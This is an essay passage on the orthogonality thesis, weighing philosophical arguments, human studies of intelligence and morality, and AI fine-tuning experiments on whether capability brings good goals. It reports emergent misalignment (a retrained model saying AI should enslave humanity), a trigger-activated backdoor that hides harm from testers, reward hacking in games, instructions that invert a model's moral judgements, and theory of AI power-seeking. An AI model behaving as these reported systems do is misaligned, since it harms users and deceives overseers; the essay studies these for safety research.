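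Dung, in a plainer summary also called *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, uses a football team to illustrate why an agent might keep its goals. If you want your team to win, changing that goal might lead you to join the other side, which would make your team less likely to win. You could know all about the other team's merits and still have no reason to switch.

He also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. It is hard to tell from this whether intelligence gave the others moral insight, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had strong reasons to oppose Hitler regardless of their intelligence.

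People seem to revise their final goals after thinking about them, which is an obvious difficulty for Dung. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up. This makes human goals look stable only by treating almost everything people care about as a means to something else. A hunger striker who risks death for a cause seems to care more about the cause than about food, and it would be odd to call the cause a means to satisfying a biological drive. Dung also replies, more plausibly, that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and final goals could be independent in AI even if they aren't in people.

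### Moral truth and the amoralist

Greater intelligence can guarantee better ends only if something connects knowing what is right with wanting to do it. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. Moral internalism, in its strong form, holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If both views are true and a superintelligent AI would learn the moral truths, it seems to follow that the AI would want to act morally.

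Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the true figure lower.

Philosophers usually test internalism with the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well in theory but feels no motivation to act on it. An example would be an ethics professor who gives wise advice and publishes brilliant papers about theft, but steals from her colleagues without a qualm.

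She could exist even if moral realism is true, because she can agree that theft is objectively wrong, much as a smoker can agree that cigarettes cause cancer. She could also exist if intelligent people can discover moral truths, since by any ordinary test she knows more of them than her colleagues do.

Only internalism rules out a person who sincerely judges theft to be wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. On this view, she doesn't sincerely judge theft to be wrong. She either uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong or doesn't fully possess the concept. Her lack of motivation disqualifies her, however intelligent she is. Dung argues that internalism therefore doesn't exclude an AI that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the AI wasn't making a genuine moral judgement.

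This creates a dilemma for the argument that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral. If a genuine moral judgement requires only knowledge and reasoning, the professor makes such judgements and internalism is false. If it also requires motivation, internalism may be true, but intelligence alone does not guarantee that an AI will make any moral judgements.

Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI need not be either. Even when a moral judgement does motivate, a stronger motive can override it, as Kant recognised.

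A more ambitious view, which Yudkowsky calls "universalist moral internalism", is that what is right must motivate any being that understands it. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph, and they would if highly intelligent agents had to understand them. But suppose a paperclip maximiser could predict with extreme accuracy everything humans would say and think about morality. Someone could insist that it didn't truly understand morality, but it would be just as dangerous. The view would matter more if it implied that an amoral AI must be worse at something else, such as science or engineering, because people could check that.

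*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, humans and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree about them, and that an AI which is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also says that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that we deserve praise and blame only because we can. An AI that could break moral laws might do so even if it knew them perfectly. Agreement about mathematics doesn't raise this problem, because accepting a proof doesn't require being good.

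### What is possible and what is likely

So far, the orthogonality thesis has meant only that highly intelligent agents with bad or pointless goals are possible. This weak thesis holds up reasonably well against the objections from Müller and Cannon and from moral realism, but we can infer little from it about which AI systems people are likely to build.

*The Obliqueness Thesis* finds Bostrom's phrase "could in principle" ambiguous. An agent might be possible for every combination of intelligence and goal, even if some combinations are much more natural and likely than others. A stronger thesis would be that an AI's goals and abilities vary independently under the methods developers actually use. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people defend the weaker thesis and then write as if they had established something like the stronger one, which may lead them to exaggerate the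 chance of hostile AI.

The weak thesis still supports a modest conclusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes it to mean that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular. That is a reason not to be extremely confident about a new system's goals before releasing it, but not a reason to expect the goals to be bad.

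Dung offers some evidence for the stronger thesis from reinforcement learning, a method that trains an AI by rewarding it for certain results. Developers can choose almost any rule for giving rewards, and the system gets better at earning them. Some video-game systems became very good at collecting points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game properly. But Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train the wide range of abilities a superintelligent AI would need. If they couldn't, needing those abilities would place some limits on the AI's goals.

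Language models give critics of the strong thesis a better case, because these models learn from human writing. Heylighen thinks this gives them human values, and he calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that today's language models already understand morality and instructions quite well, so we can't assume a superintelligent AI would understand them so poorly that it would follow a badly worded goal to disaster.

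This makes one route to a paperclip maximiser less likely. A system that is trying to do what its user wants will do better if it understands that the user doesn't want to die. But Dung's distinction between understanding and caring still applies. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* itself accepts that goals may go somewhat wrong in unfamiliar situations, and that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

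In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, Bennett (2025) objects that no agent is separate from the machine or body that carries out its decisions. He argues that every body favours some goals over others, just as AIXI's score depends on the reference machine. If so, intelligence and goals aren't independent. But he also says that any body can be ideal for some goal, so the connection doesn't favour good goals. For example, a body suited to bending wire would presumably favour making paperclips.

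*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, accepts that reason alone can't compel a mind to adopt any goal, but argues that competition between AI systems would favour those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open. A paperclip maximiser can also do these things in order to make more paperclips later, and Yudkowsky argues that it would therefore be at no disadvantage. But once it starts production, it uses up metal that a rival could turn into computers. The essay may therefore be right that competition would eliminate some pointless goals. It doesn't claim that good goals would replace them. If AI systems converge on any goal, the essay expects it to be the pursuit of intelligence itself.

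Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there might be several final goals on which a reflective AI could settle. If only one goal were stable, every sufficiently reflective AI would end up with it, whatever goal it started with. If almost any goal were stable, an AI would usually keep its original one. With a handful of stable goals, an AI might revise its goal many times before settling, but the result would still depend on its starting goal, and greater intelligence wouldn't make up for a bad one. Developers would need to give the AI a starting goal from which its own reflection led to a good final goal, but the starting goal wouldn't have to be perfect.

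## What the evidence shows about ability and conduct

Arguments about stable goals concern which kinds of mind are possible. Psychologists have studied for decades whether more intelligent people actually behave better, and AI researchers can now retrain a model to behave badly and test whether it has become less capable.

Good behaviour can have several causes, though. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper has to know what a fair price is, but he may charge it either because he cares about the child or because a reputation for cheating is bad for business. Greater intelligence could help him work out what is fair and what is profitable without changing his motives. Watching him serve regular customers won't show whether it also changes his motives, since he has a business reason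 to treat them fairly. Watching him serve a stranger who is leaving town that afternoon would be more useful, because he would have less to lose by cheating.

### Cooperating because it pays

Economists have tried something similar with students. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016 working paper; final version 2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos studied 792 people playing this game and several others. In some sessions they grouped students by scores on a reasoning test, without telling the students why.

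Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Players changed partners after each game.

At first, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but ended at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring ones.

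A player whose partner is cooperating earns 50 points by defecting and 48 by cooperating. If the partner responds by defecting for the rest of the game, the player can expect 25 points in each of three more rounds, for a total of 125. If both keep cooperating, the player can expect 192 points over the same four rounds. Low-scoring players were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule correctly but fail to apply it. In another game, the stag hunt, defecting brings no immediate gain, and the low- and high-scoring groups cooperated equally well.

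The abler players' cooperation seems to have depended on the prospect of further rounds with the same partner, not simply on a liking for cooperation. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. Players could still gain by cooperating, but it was riskier. Suppose that every partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects. With these payoffs, it is worth starting to cooperate if at least 16 per cent of partners are cooperative in the longer game, or at least 38 per cent in the shorter one.

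The students' accounts of their motives fit this interpretation. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. Ability didn't predict how people played in the first round either. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, made people more cooperative at first, but the effect wore off. It seems that kindness influenced how people treated a new partner and intelligence influenced what they learned from the results.

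Ability can also make people less cooperative. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because abler players trusted less able partners less. In one version of a game where the two players prefer different outcomes, the abler players tried to force their own preferred outcome.

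Trust outside the laboratory also depends on more than ability. *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, which uses data on 24,140 people in the United Kingdom, found that the link between cognitive ability and trust in others varied with how disadvantaged a participant's childhood had been.

### Knowing what is right

Intelligence should help most with working out what is right, since that involves reasoning. But moral reasoning also requires people to be fair to the other side, and intelligence seems to do little to make them fairer.

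In one experiment, psychologists told university students that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. When asked whether the United States should ban it, 78 per cent said yes. Other students read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 per cent said Germany should ban it. Students of above-average ability showed this bias as much as the others did.

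Psychologists call this myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions or group. Researchers also looked for it in university students' views on 15 other issues. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The abler students did not show less bias on any issue. University students vary less in ability than the general population, which tends to weaken correlations, but several of the correlations in this research were zero.

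People with greater ability are better at reasoning impartially when told to set their opinions aside. For example, they are better at seeing that this argument is valid even though its conclusion is false: "All things that are smoked are good for the health. Cigarettes are smoked. Therefore, cigarettes are good for the health." But they seem no more likely to notice for themselves that they should set their opinions aside.

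This partly supports Antony's suggestion that intelligence helps selfish people make excuses. More intelligent people think of more arguments about a controversial question, but most of the extra arguments support their own position. Someone who wants to keep a wallet she has found will probably think of more reasons for keeping it if she is clever.

People may also lack moral ideas that they could easily have learned. *Intelligence and Moral Development (2025)*, a review of research since 1941, uses the term "mindware" for learned rules and habits of thought, and suggests that some of them concern morality. It gives the example of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre, who shouted at a staff member when she tried to inspect his bag, which contained irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother. Other residents pointed out that he hadn't considered her point of view and had no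 reason to assume she would take the photographs. A reasoning test might not have revealed either mistake, and Mac could learn to avoid both without becoming more intelligent.

Researchers have also asked whether ability affects which moral views people hold. In trolley dilemmas, participants judge whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several others. *Bright Mind, Moral Mind?* found that cognitive ability didn't predict whether people favoured saving the larger number. The data were about seven times more likely if ability had no effect than if it had one. People's motivation to think hard did seem to matter.

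*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes a more surprising result from Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates. They gave two samples of British adults, of 463 and 857 people, tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning and a questionnaire about six moral values (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). In both samples, people with higher ability tended to endorse all six values less strongly, though the associations were modest.

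The questionnaire recorded which values people said were important to them, not whether they acted on those values, so it doesn't show that clever people care less. Someone who hesitates to agree with a general statement about compassion may be thinking of exceptions, and could still be kind to her neighbours. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* reports weak associations in the opposite direction, with more intelligent people valuing benevolence more. These associations came entirely from crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge) rather than fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems), so education or upbringing could be part of the explanation.

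None of these studies can establish that more able people are better at knowing what is right, because the researchers have no agreed set of correct answers to moral questions.

### Clever villains and stupid ones

Psychologists have studied lack of concern for others more directly through three personality traits called the Dark Triad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people, narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness.

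O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested two opposing hypotheses about the Dark Triad traits. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people exploit others more, perhaps because they are better at avoiding the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less able people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in more respectable ways. The researchers combined 48 samples with 10,313 participants and found support for neither hypothesis. Average correlations between ability and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. At a correlation of 0.05, ability accounts for 0.25 per cent of the variation in a trait.

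*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later review, covered 143 studies. Its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, according to the website Clearer Thinking. Clearer Thinking also tested 701 people and found that those with higher IQs were somewhat less narcissistic (a correlation of −0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24), but no less Machiavellian. One sample shouldn't count for much against so many others, though neither review covered sadism.

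Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires in which people describe themselves. A clever manipulator may realise it is unwise to admit he enjoys manipulating people, so the questionnaires could miss some people like him. O'Boyle and colleagues also left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and nearly all of their samples came from the United States or Canada.

Even with perfect measurements, an average correlation of zero could hide large effects. Suppose greater intelligence makes half of all people reflect on others' suffering and become two points kinder on some scale, but makes the other half feel superior and become two points more callous. The correlation between intelligence and kindness would be zero, even though intelligence had changed everyone. The studies give a small hint of such differences. The correlation between ability and Machiavellianism was slightly positive among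 students (0.08) and slightly negative among adults outside universities (−0.04).

These results make it hard to believe that intelligence reliably produces good or bad character. They are weaker evidence that it never affects anyone's motives.

### Low scores and crime

Terman based his claim that people with very low scores were potential criminals largely on surveys of prisons. Much better data now exist. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) compared the intelligence test scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 with court records up to 2009. Nearly all Swedish men took the test when the army called them up at about 18.

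Men with a violent conviction had lower scores on average. Among the full brothers in the study, the difference was 0.72 standard deviations, or about 11 IQ points. The pattern held across the whole range of scores, so men with high scores had fewer convictions than men with average ones.

This could happen even if low ability causes no violence. A neglectful home, for example, might both hold back a boy's learning and make him aggressive. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size hardly changed the result, but those measures could miss much of what happens in a home. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who usually share parents, income and neighbourhood if they grow up together.

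The link between ability and violence was about half as strong between full brothers, with a coefficient of −0.10 instead of −0.19. By a rough calculation, the larger coefficient means that about 5.5 per cent of men with an average score would have a violent conviction, compared with 11 per cent of men scoring 15 IQ points lower. With the smaller coefficient, the second figure would be about 8 per cent. In either case, roughly nine out of ten of the lower-scoring men would have no violent conviction.

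Part of the reduction comes from measurement error, which makes up more of the difference between brothers' scores because brothers tend to have similar ability. But Frisell and colleagues calculated that realistic errors would reduce the coefficient only to between −0.17 and −0.14, so something that brothers share must also contribute.

The remaining link might still have nothing to do with intelligence. Comparing brothers doesn't rule out traits that differ between them about as much as ability does. Impulsiveness may be one of these traits, and an impulsive man could do badly at school, lose patience with the test and get into fights.

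Clever offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction. In *IQ and delinquency*, Moffitt and Silva (1988) compared three groups of 13-year-olds: delinquents with a police record, delinquents without one, and children with no history of delinquency. Both delinquent groups had lower average IQs than the other children, and they did not differ significantly from each other. So differences in who gets caught don't seem to explain the whole link between low IQ and delinquency, at least at that age.

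In *Self Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects Genius Level IQ*, Oleson and Chappell (2012) asked 465 people with very high IQs about eight offences and compared them with 756 people of average IQ. The high-IQ group reported more offending and more arrests but fewer convictions, which suggests that court records underestimate their offending. The result is poor evidence that highly intelligent people are crueller, because the eight offences included carrying a concealed weapon and attempting suicide, neither of which requires ill will towards others.

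If low ability does cause some violence, it could do so by making it harder to foresee prison, find a job or settle an argument with words. In that case, the shopkeeper who doesn't cheat and the man who doesn't throw a punch may both be good at seeing what is in their interest. Frisell and colleagues mention a few clinical studies in which more intelligent psychopaths were more prone to violence. They doubt that this has much influence on the overall link between low ability and violence, but it fits Plato's view of the clever rogue.

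### Training ability and training character

AI researchers can train one copy of a language model to be kind and another to be cruel, then give both the same ability tests. This comes close to raising the same child in two different ways and comparing the IQ scores, which is impossible.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. First it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which gives it much of its knowledge and skill. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, partly so that it will follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The stages overlap in what they teach, since the original text contains many moral opinions and later training can also improve skills such as mathematics. But researchers can give a finished model a little more training, called fine-tuning, to see whether its conduct changes while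 its abilities stay the same.

In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, which the original model rarely did. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the work, reports that the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. For example, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nature Asia notes that it also occurred in other models, and that it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

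A fine-tuned model may give a harmful answer because its character has changed or because it has lost knowledge. If it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, for example, fine-tuning may have made it hostile or damaged its knowledge of medicine. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies of emergent misalignment can't distinguish these explanations. Such studies often use fewer than 50 questions and report a single overall rate of misalignment.

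Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 questions that covers eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and tracks the model's abilities separately. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of harmful or otherwise misleading examples. For all but one of these sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers. These comparison models showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the content of the answers caused it, not fine-tuning in general. They also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

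Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about ability in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They took ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance and generated answers in the style of an evil character. They then fine-tuned two fairly small models on these answers, and other copies of the models on answers that were merely incorrect. They measured ability with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

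| Fine-tuned on | Malicious intent | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Evil answers | Much higher | Almost unchanged |
| Incorrect answers | Close to zero | Lower |

The models that became malicious kept their knowledge, and none of the models that lost knowledge became malicious. This is what we would expect if ability and character can vary separately. However, Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. Other researchers have induced emergent misalignment with incorrect advice, so the contrast may be weaker under a broader definition.

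MMLU also covers only some abilities. *Knowingly Wrong (2026)* reports on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which researchers fine-tuned on true or false material about Brexit and a German cannabis law. The versions that became misaligned scored within about one point of the original on MMLU but were somewhat worse at following instructions. Bad character may therefore slightly reduce ability, or the fine-tuning may have caused the misalignment and the decline separately.

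In another of Su's experiments, a model learned to behave badly only when a particular word or phrase appeared before the user's question. Without this trigger, it behaved almost normally. The same model, with the same abilities, could be harmful or well behaved depending on whether the prompt contained the trigger. People who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would probably think well of its character, and they couldn't detect the problem from its high ability scores.

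A model's habits are connected, so training that changes one often changes others. Learning to write insecure code, for example, can make a model behave badly in other areas. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave in just one area if the training penalises it for changing its other answers. Without that penalty, it tends to become bad in general, which is the easier and more stable way to fit the examples. Different kinds of bad conduct therefore seem closely connected to one another in these models, but only loosely connected to ability.

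### A test from science fiction

Some researchers think the behaviour of current models counts against the orthogonality thesis. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall decisions that robots and AI systems make in 824 works of science fiction and related non-fiction, and turn them into questions. One question is about the paperclip maximiser, and the possible answers include sacrificing humans for paperclips, asking its creators for guidance, and finding a method that harms nobody.

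Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions as desirable or undesirable, and the main results use the 189 answers on which they all agreed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 79.4 per cent of the time. The fictional machines chose actions that people approved of in only 21.2 per cent of cases. Sermanet and colleagues argue that AI naturally acquires common sense as it approaches general intelligence, so a machine capable of taking over the world would be unlikely to misunderstand a request for paperclips.

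They have a point about misunderstanding. Gemini recognised that people who ask for paperclips don't want to die, and the researchers failed to trick it with altered versions of the story. But the model only had to classify answers on the benchmark, so Dung's imaginary AI, which writes excellent ethics papers and makes paperclips anyway, would score very highly.

Another result in the same paper supports the orthogonality thesis. When the researchers told Gemini to reverse its understanding of good and bad, its agreement with people fell from 79.4 to 23.3 per cent, close to the 20.6 per cent (100 − 79.4) it would have scored by reversing every judgment. It was therefore about as good at identifying the wrong answer as the right one, and a short instruction determined which it gave. Like AIXI's twin sister, which needs as much skill to avoid rewards as AIXI needs to get them, the reversed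 model had to distinguish good answers from bad ones in order to reject the good ones.

Written rules gave some protection. With the single rule "Do what is best for humanity", the reversed model agreed with people 44.4 per cent of the time, presumably because it had also reversed the meaning of "best". With a list of 128 detailed rules, about 309,000 characters long, agreement rose to 92.3 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the detailed rules, because when using them Sermanet and colleagues asked the model whether an answer broke a rule, which is a simpler question than whether it is desirable. The model's ability was the same throughout, but its verdicts depended on what people had put in the prompt.

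The main results also come from a single model, so they can't show what happens as models become more intelligent. In the fine-tuning experiments, changing a model's character left its ability much the same. But neutrality in motivation depends on what happens to character when ability increases, which these experiments also don't show.

A better experiment would train a series of increasingly capable models on the same text, with the same character training or none, so that they shared a background as the Swedish brothers shared an upbringing. Researchers could then give each model a goal and test whether it would give up some progress toward that goal to avoid harming people when nobody appeared to be watching. Comparing the strongest and weakest models on the market is a poor substitute because their developers may have put different amounts of work into safety.

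If the more capable models behaved better, intelligence might have improved their aims, or they might have absorbed more of the human values in the text they all learned from. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with text from a society with terrible values and see whether the most capable model rejected those values.

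## How intelligence differs from power

Power is what an agent can bring about in its situation, given its resources, position and allies as well as its skill. It can change while intelligence stays the same. An outgoing American president loses command of the armed forces at noon on inauguration day, but would get about the same IQ score just before and just after. A single instruction made Gemini put its understanding of right and wrong to the opposite use, but the model could only label answers on a benchmark. If a hospital had let it manage drug orders, it could have done far more good or harm with the same intelligence.

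### Hobbes on the means to an end

Hobbes (1651) treated a good mind as one source of power among many. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, he defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Some of these means are natural, such as unusual strength, prudence or eloquence. Others are "instrumental", such as riches, reputation, friends and good luck, which people get through their natural powers or by fortune and then use to get more.

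"Apparent" means that the goal only has to seem good to the person pursuing it, so power in this sense is as neutral in content as instrumental intelligence. Hobbes added that people honour great and difficult deeds as signs of power whether or not the deeds are just. The ancient Greeks, for example, praised the god Mercury for his thefts.

Hobbes compared the growth of power to a heavy object that moves faster the further it goes. Two equally skilful investors might both earn 5 per cent in a year, but the one who starts with £1,000 gains £50 and the one who starts with £1 million gains £50,000. The gap in their wealth widens every year, although neither has become a better investor.

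Some abilities bring power only if other people recognise them. Hobbes called the sciences "small Power" because only people who already know a good deal of science can tell who else does. Eloquence brings more power because it looks like prudence, and people let those they consider prudent govern them. Hobbes also thought a man's worth to others depends on what they need. A good general is worth more in wartime, and an honest judge is worth more in peacetime. When the war ends, the general probably has less power even though he is as skilled as before.

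### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that a popular definition of intelligence fails to distinguish it from power. When he defined intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world.

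1. Suppose that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains.
2. The person with the most power has the most of this ability.
3. Nobody has had more power than Stalin.
4. So Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.
5. That is absurd, so the definition must really be a definition of power.

Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about where power comes from, because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. He argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives its president a great deal of authority. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate intelligence from power.

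The second premise is the weakest. Someone can accept the definition and still insist on comparing people who start with the same resources, much as Legg and Hutter evaluate every agent in the same environments. To compare Stalin with a Moscow clerk, we would have to ask what the clerk would have achieved as head of the Soviet state, or what Stalin would have achieved as a clerk. Stalin might still have done well, since he was a cobbler's son who outmanoeuvred several rivals for the leadership, but we have no way to test how much of that was luck.

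This reply requires a definition of intelligence that specifies equal starting points, a condition people often leave out. Russell's definition, for example, excludes luck but not wealth, because a billionaire's actions can be expected to achieve more of his objectives than a poor man's. Patel's argument is therefore a good objection to the short definition, but not to one that includes this condition.

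Another reply is that the ability to gain authority and trust is partly a mental ability. One reader of Patel's essay commented that it treats intelligence as mainly abstract, scientific or technical, although power often depends on a wider set of abilities. A politician has to work out what an audience wants to hear, which allies will desert her and when to call an election. People can solve these problems well or badly, and IQ tests contain few of them. If we count skill at solving them as intelligence, then intelligence explains more of political success, but not the advantages of a famous surname or rich relatives.

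Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He claims that developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks isn't strongly correlated with power.

### Playing without a rook

Chess lets us measure skill separately from resources. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen would probably beat you even if he started without a rook, unless you are a chess master. The greater the skill gap, the more pieces he would have to give up to make the game roughly even.

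The size of the handicap can therefore measure the difference in skill. Chess players commonly value a knight at three pawns and a queen at nine. If Carlsen plays evenly with one opponent when he gives up a knight and with another when he gives up his queen, his advantage in skill is worth about three pawns against the first and nine against the second.

This works because a rook moves the same way for everybody and both players want checkmate. Outside chess, people want different things, and there is no agreed rate for converting money into friends or soldiers. If two people open similar cafés on the same street and one earns as much profit as the other after starting with half the money, she is probably better at running a café. It is much harder to say how large an army would make up for a foolish general.

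The handicap also shows that skill can't fully replace resources. Carlsen could at best draw against a beginner if he had only his king, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe another way to recognise skill without counting resources. They call Alice "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob if Bob can't predict any way in which she is failing to pursue her goals. When an ordinary player thinks Carlsen has made a bad move, the player should assume that he himself has missed something. But a prisoner could be efficient relative to her guard and still be in her cell ten years later. The guard can't think of a better escape plan than hers, and perhaps no plan would work.

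### A formula for power

Computer scientists have also tried to measure power directly. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They calculate how much power an agent has in a particular situation like this:

1. Assign a random reward to every state the agent could be in.
2. Work out the best total reward the agent could get from its present situation.
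3. Repeat this for many other random assignments of rewards.
4. Average the results.

In symbols, with minor simplifications:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's present state.
- R(s) is the reward for being there. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much future rewards count. If it is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent as much.
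- V\*(s) is the best total the agent can expect from that state onwards.
- (1 − γ) ÷ γ turns the total into an average per step, since totals can become enormous when the future counts for nearly as much as the present.

The rewards are random, so they are as likely to favour cruel goals as kind ones. Money gives an agent power in this sense because it helps with many possible goals, and being tied up takes power away because it hinders most of them.

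A simpler example shows how power depends on both choices and skill. Suppose that people are choosing between job offers, and that each job is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to them, with every value equally likely. A perfect chooser always takes the best job on offer. A random chooser takes any job. A hurried chooser looks at only two offers and takes the better one. These are the average values of the jobs they end up with:

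| | One offer | Three offers | Nine offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hurried chooser | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Perfect chooser | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The perfect chooser takes the best of *n* such offers, which is worth *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) on average. With only one offer, she does no better on average than the random chooser does with three, because she has nothing to choose between and he can't tell which of his offers is best.

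There is therefore no general answer to how much of someone's power comes from intelligence. Choosing perfectly adds 0.25 when there are three offers, 0.40 when there are nine and nothing when there is one. Asking for a single share is like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. We can still ask how much difference it would make to change either intelligence or the number of offers while keeping the other the same.

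The main formula leaves out differences in skill, because V\* assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice. Turner and colleagues recognise that this can give odd results. Someone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning numbers, but it seems wrong to say that she has the power to win. They therefore propose a version in an appendix that uses the best plan the agent knows.

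The two versions can give different answers about which situation gives an agent more power. In an example adapted from the appendix, one corridor has two exits that are both easy to find. A second corridor has three exits and an astronomical number of doors. Two of the exits have only one door each, and every other door leads to the third. If the exits have random values, as the jobs did, the first corridor is worth 0.67 to anyone who can compare exits. The second is worth 0.75 to an expert who knows every door, but only 0.50 to a newcomer, who will almost certainly find just one exit. So the second corridor gives the expert more power than the first does, but gives the newcomer less. Learning about the doors would increase the newcomer's power there, even if the building stayed the same.

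Power also depends on which goals go into the average. A monk who wants only to stay in his cell can achieve everything he wants there, so if we counted only his goals, the cell would give him as much power as possible. Turner and colleagues address this by swapping the rewards between states and counting how often each situation is the better one. Suppose a door on the left leads to one room, a door on the right leads to two, and an agent wants to be in exactly one of the three rooms. The right-hand door is the correct choice for two of the three possible wishes.

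Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is the best policy for most rewards. But "most" here counts every way of assigning the rewards equally. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so we can't infer from the proof how often a real system would have a goal that favours keeping its options open. Gaining power also isn't always the best policy, and Turner and colleagues construct a case in which the route that offers more power is a detour for most goals.

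### Power among other people

In this formula, other people are part of the environment, like doors and corridors. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when gaining this kind of power means taking it from someone else. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, instead follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist.

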